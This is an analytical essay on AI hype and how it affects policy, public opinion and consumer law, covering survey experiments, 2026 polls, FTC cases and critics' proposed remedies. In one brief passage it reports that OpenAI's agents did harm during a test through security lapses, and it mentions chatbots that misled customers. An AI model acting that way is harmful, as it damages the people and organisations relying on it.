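Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI in policy documents as an inevitable and disruptive force that called for leadership. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises Bareis and Katzenbach's argument that such language creates a "lock-in", because a government that has promised results and spent money needs the investment to pay off. This resembles van Lente's account of how promises turn into requirements.

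But the four governments planned quite different things, so believing AI was inevitable evidently left them a lot to decide. They may also have made their decisions before adopting this language, since officials who already wanted to fund AI would have good reason to call it unavoidable when justifying the spending.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the stories that three groups tell about AI, using one text for each: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harm that AI is already doing, especially to marginalised people. They conclude that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

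MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments stop the development of superintelligence, and it wants them to build an international "off switch". This weakens the comparison, because MIRI doesn't treat catastrophe as inevitable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also see these stories in policy. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which they read as assuming that more computing power means more danger. President Trump's 2025 order on American leadership treats AI as a contest between nations. The two researchers admit they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved. A manifesto and a government order may be similar because one influenced the other or because their writers were responding to the same events.

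It would be more informative to follow a single safety requirement through successive drafts of a law and find out who removed it and what reasons they gave. Legislators can accept the story about an AI race and still vote against a measure it is used to justify, as the Senate did when it rejected the moratorium on state AI laws.

### Experiments on the public

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of hype's effects so far, a randomised survey experiment conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a statement, invented for the study, in which a politician said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies to keep the country at the cutting edge. Others read a pessimistic statement about lost jobs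 and worse working conditions, a balanced statement, or no statement.

Of the people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0. If everyone in the three countries had read the optimistic statement and reacted similarly, more than 60% would still have wanted intervention. When choosing among specific policies, people who read the optimistic statement became slightly more supportive of regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimism simply makes people complacent.

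In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news raised people's belief that AI would help the environment by about 21 points. It lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The bad news raised support for regulation by about 5 points, which was significant. The good news had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, raising it by about 15 points, which matters because promoters often want public money as well as freedom from rules.

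In another experiment, in March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading any of these forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but didn't change which policies they supported. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

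This experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With four equal groups, each would have had about 610 people. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, chance alone will often produce a difference between two such groups of anything up to

1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. An effect as small as the 2.6 points in Battiston's experiment would usually go unnoticed. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on policy preferences, but not against a small one.

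None of these experiments tests the effect of calling AI inevitable. Menon and Zhang varied the date, but didn't tell some people that the change was unavoidable and others that it depended on their choices. A fairly simple direct test could give everyone the same description of software that reads chest scans. Half would also read that every hospital will use it by 2030 whatever anyone decides, and the other half that hospitals and regulators are still deciding. Participants could then be asked whether the software should have to pass a safety test, whether objecting would make any difference, and whether they want to send a comment to the regulator. The last two questions matter most, because people who still want a safety test may stop asking for one if they think the software is inevitable.

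### Five polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five national polls in 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. These results suggest that promotional rhetoric does not work mainly by persuading the public.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answers counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
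|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
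| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered a delay "until their safety can be evaluated", which is easier to support than a delay with no stated purpose. CBS asked only about the speed of research and development. The Quinnipiac question is closer to the choice regulators face before a release, so its result is encouraging for people who want safety tests, though Quinnipiac didn't mention any downside of waiting.

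The summer's incidents don't fully explain these majorities, because in January 59% of the voters in the Fox poll already thought AI was moving too quickly. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of US voters by the advocacy group Institute for Family Studies, only 8% chose "exciting" as the description closest to their view of AI, while 71% chose "concerning" or "a big threat".

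Promotion has therefore not won over most Americans. It may have softened their opposition, since nobody knows what the polls would look like without it, but the experiments suggest that any such effect would be small.

### Why an unpopular pace can continue

To release a product, a company needs investors to fund it, buyers to adopt it and officials not to intervene. It can persuade each group separately, without winning over most of the public. For example, the superintendent in Los Angeles bought a chatbot for half a million students without asking them.

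Researchers know much less about these groups than about the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023. Over that period, as ChatGPT became famous, local officials became more pessimistic about AI's effects on the economy and democracy, and more supportive of regulating it. A year of intense promotion doesn't seem to have persuaded them either. But local officials have little say over what companies like OpenAI release, so comparable surveys of federal officials, hospital managers or venture capitalists would be more useful.

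Politicians can also ignore a majority that has other priorities. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, cites a Fox News poll in which only 1% of Americans named AI as their most important issue. Data centres have since become a major issue. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists places that have temporarily halted data centre construction, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. People may find it easier to organise against a building that strains the local power supply than against a software release, which they may not hear about until afterwards.

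Rhetoric might also make people feel that objecting is useless, though the evidence for this is limited and indirect. In Battiston's experiment, people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition about automation and AI. Overall, about 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% followed the link and signed. Some may have thought signing was pointless, and others probably just wanted to finish the survey.

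Gloomy messages may also discourage people. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, ran experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Those who read that AI replaces jobs were less willing to engage politically with its future than those who read that it creates them. This should worry critics who hope that bad news will mobilise people. Granulo suggests telling the public that AI's future is "not predetermined", according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*. The idea is sensible but still needs testing, because the experiments compared messages about jobs.

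### What consumer law can reach

Some hype is already illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so it can sometimes act against a company that never checked its claim without having to prove that the product fails.

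In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and the FTC made the order final in early 2025. Three others were against businesses that promised customers large incomes from online shops supposedly run with AI. The agency continued to pursue such schemes under the Trump administration and obtained orders that barred operators from selling business opportunities.

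In the fifth case, the FTC argued that people could use Rytr's writing assistant, which could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, to fill the internet with fake ones. The two Republican commissioners dissented. In December 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, set aside its order against Rytr. It said that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation, and it cited the White House's AI Action Plan. The reversal weakened oversight of AI because the agency gave up an attempt to hold a company responsible for what customers might do with its tool, but the agency kept enforcing the rule against companies lying about their own products.

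Another case from 2024 shows how a false claim can lead to an unsafe deployment. Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. The FTC said that the company had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student. Evolv settled that November and had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but those schools had already relied on the scanners.

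A forecast is much harder to challenge than a claim about what a product does now. "Our scanner detects knives" can be tested today, but nobody can yet show that "AI will transform school safety within five years" is false. A court would probably treat that forecast as opinion or as the sort of vague boast that no reasonable buyer relies on. US securities law also protects many forecasts by public companies if the company adds meaningful warnings. But some promises about the future can still be challenged. When someone says that customers will earn $10,000 a month, they imply that they have evidence of earlier customers doing so, and the FTC can ask to see it.

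These laws don't cover most of the rhetoric in this debate. People don't buy products because Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and Andreessen's claim that slowing AI would lead to deaths is a political argument, which the First Amendment protects. Changing this would be unwise. A law that punished mistaken forecasts would also apply to Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents, and it would give people with inside knowledge a strong reason to keep quiet.

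Consumer law also requires evidence only for what a company claims about its product, so a company that promises nothing about safety can release an untested chatbot without deceiving anyone. California's case over the names of Tesla's driver assistance systems had the same limit, since Tesla could comply by changing its marketing. Other existing laws cover more than advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix mention a 2024 ruling that made Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, and a 2026 German ruling that made chatbot operators liable for false statements their systems generate. Rulings like these give companies a reason to check what their products tell people, even if they advertise nothing about accuracy or safety.

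### Correcting the claims

Critics of AI agree that there is a lot of hype, but they disagree about what to do, largely because they have different ideas of how hype does harm. One remedy is to correct false claims, as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna do in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They want teachers, workers and policymakers to recognise hype and question the words that companies use. The last chapter also proposes rules and ways of refusing AI, according to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026). In Tech Policy Press' *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender and Hanna discuss how workers can organise.

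Corrections help most when someone is about to rely on a false belief. A school that had known how often Evolv's scanners missed knives could have kept its old metal detectors. But the polls suggest that most Americans aren't enthusiastic about AI in the first place, so their general attitude doesn't need correcting.

It is also unclear how much general lessons about AI improve people's understanding. In a pilot survey for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read a one-sentence definition of it as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and answered the questions again. Their scores improved, but because everyone read some version of the definition, part of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. Only 21% said that their understanding of AI had changed.

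If AI's abilities are largely real, this kind of lesson can lead people to underestimate them, as Lin says of slogans such as "stochastic parrots". A critic who calls the whole field a con also loses credibility with people who have used a chatbot to fix their software. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, notes that dismissing claims about powerful AI as Silicon Valley "marketing ploys" is itself an effective rhetorical strategy. It can persuade people whether or not the claims are true. It is safer to correct specific claims and to be just as willing to report when a product does what its maker says.

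### Treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are concerned that exaggerating AI's promise or its dangers leads to bad policy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill people. They favour making society more resilient to accidents and misuse over drastic measures to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

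Their approach handles impressive new abilities better than debunking does, because it separates what a model can do from whether anyone should rely on it. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology will expect it to go through the usual checks. Even if a model read chest scans better than most doctors in a test, a hospital would still need to find out how well it performs on the hospital's own patients, who checks the results, and what happens when the software fails.

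But the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes partly from regulators, whom promoters are trying to persuade to be less strict. The FDA loosened its guidance on medical software less than a year after their essay appeared. A powerful model can also do harm before any hospital or school adopts it, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security measures would have prevented much of that harm, given the lapses OpenAI admitted. Their view is therefore a good argument for insisting on ordinary precautions, but it gives less reassurance that companies will take them.

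### Asking whom AI serves

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, published in Liberal Currents, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer argue that critics talk too much about hype. They think the main problem is who uses AI and for what, which would remain even if every advertisement were true.

Blix and Glimmer's most striking example is the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media for reasons to cancel visas. They argue that flagging the wrong people, which critics can point to as a flaw, may help a government that wants to frighten people into silence, because anyone who might be flagged by accident has a reason to keep quiet. They make a similar argument about wages. An employer who tells workers that AI could replace them may be able to pay them less, even if the software does the job rather badly. They compare this with cheap furniture, which sells well although it often doesn't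 survive a move.

This argument holds even if AI works well, and parts of it become stronger. Accurate surveillance can be more dangerous than inaccurate surveillance, and a threat to replace someone is more convincing when the software can do the work. For such uses, whether the product works as advertised is the wrong test of whether to deploy it.

Yet Blix and Glimmer also say that AI models are inherently unable to distinguish truth from nonsense. That is too strong for a system that can run its own code or submit a proof to a program that checks it. And for many products, nobody can tell whom AI serves until someone has measured how well it works. Epic's sepsis tool served patients badly because it missed most cases, yet Blix and Glimmer want critics to stop dwelling on such gaps between promise and performance.

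### Contesting AI's spread

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) agree that accuracy isn't the main issue, but think hype matters a great deal. They argue that it helps entrench the industry by concentrating money and power, spreading AI into every sector and leaving the public with little say. They propose "not literacy, but contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and organising to pursue other paths for AI.

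The polls give this argument some support. If most people already think AI is moving too fast and it carries on at the same pace, teaching them to be more sceptical is unlikely to slow it down. The parents who petitioned New York City for its school moratorium were organised, though they may have understood AI no better than parents elsewhere.

Campaigns to contest AI are slow, and institutions resist them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of earlier campaigns, finds that institutions often begin by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible. It advises campaigners to document harm systematically, identify every company involved in a system, and prepare for a long effort. It also warns that discussing only technical questions can let the institution set the terms of the debate.

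That advice shows why contestation can't replace literacy. Someone has to know what a system does to document its harm. The engineer who warned about Los Angeles's chatbot could do so because he knew what data the software sent with each request. If AI's abilities are real, campaigners also need to know which systems to leave alone. A movement that treats every deployment as entrenchment could block a tool that finds cancers earlier, and its members couldn't notice the mistake if they had already decided that accuracy was irrelevant. Undermining the legitimacy of AI companies also has a drawback, because their staff are sometimes the only people who can report that a test has gone wrong.

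### Saying which AI

Luccioni and LaCroix worry that protesters who attack every kind of AI together strengthen the idea of a single, unstoppable force, which is the idea that companies want to sell. "AI" can mean a chatbot, a small program that helps to find breast cancer, a data centre or an imaginary superintelligence. They also think that this vagueness lets executives defend one kind of AI with the merits of another. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI", but the programs most useful for climate research are mostly far smaller than the language models that drive the construction of data centres.

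Brodeur's experiment suggests that the public conflates different kinds of AI. Reading good news about technology that saves energy in buildings made participants more willing to pay for a chatbot. This supports the worry about promoters but is weaker evidence about protesters. Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure whether angry slogans make anyone think AI is more powerful, and the campaigns against data centres that they describe are about the specific issues of electricity, water and noise.

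Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they say that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word doesn't refer to one class of technologies. "Drugs" is also a very mixed category, and the FDA regulates them by asking for different evidence for different drugs. Luccioni and LaCroix also give an example of a general AI law succeeding. The EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and they report that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced watermarks in response.

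The critics' advice to name the system is still good, particularly when someone quotes research. They cite an experiment in which programmers expected AI tools from early 2025 to speed up their work by 24% but took 19% longer with them. Newer tools are much better, so the result is little help in deciding what a company should buy now. Anyone who repeats it as a fact about "AI" fails to name the system, as does an executive who promises that "AI" will fix the climate.

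The advice is harder to follow for the most capable models, because one product can do so many things. ChatGPT can draft an essay, write software, explain a diagnosis and talk to a lonely teenager. A rule for medical software may not cover the diagnosis if OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a medical device, and a rule for companion chatbots may not cover the conversation with the teenager. Because a product's label may describe only a small part of its use, legislators who write rules for particular uses need to base them on what people do with the product, and require the company to report it.
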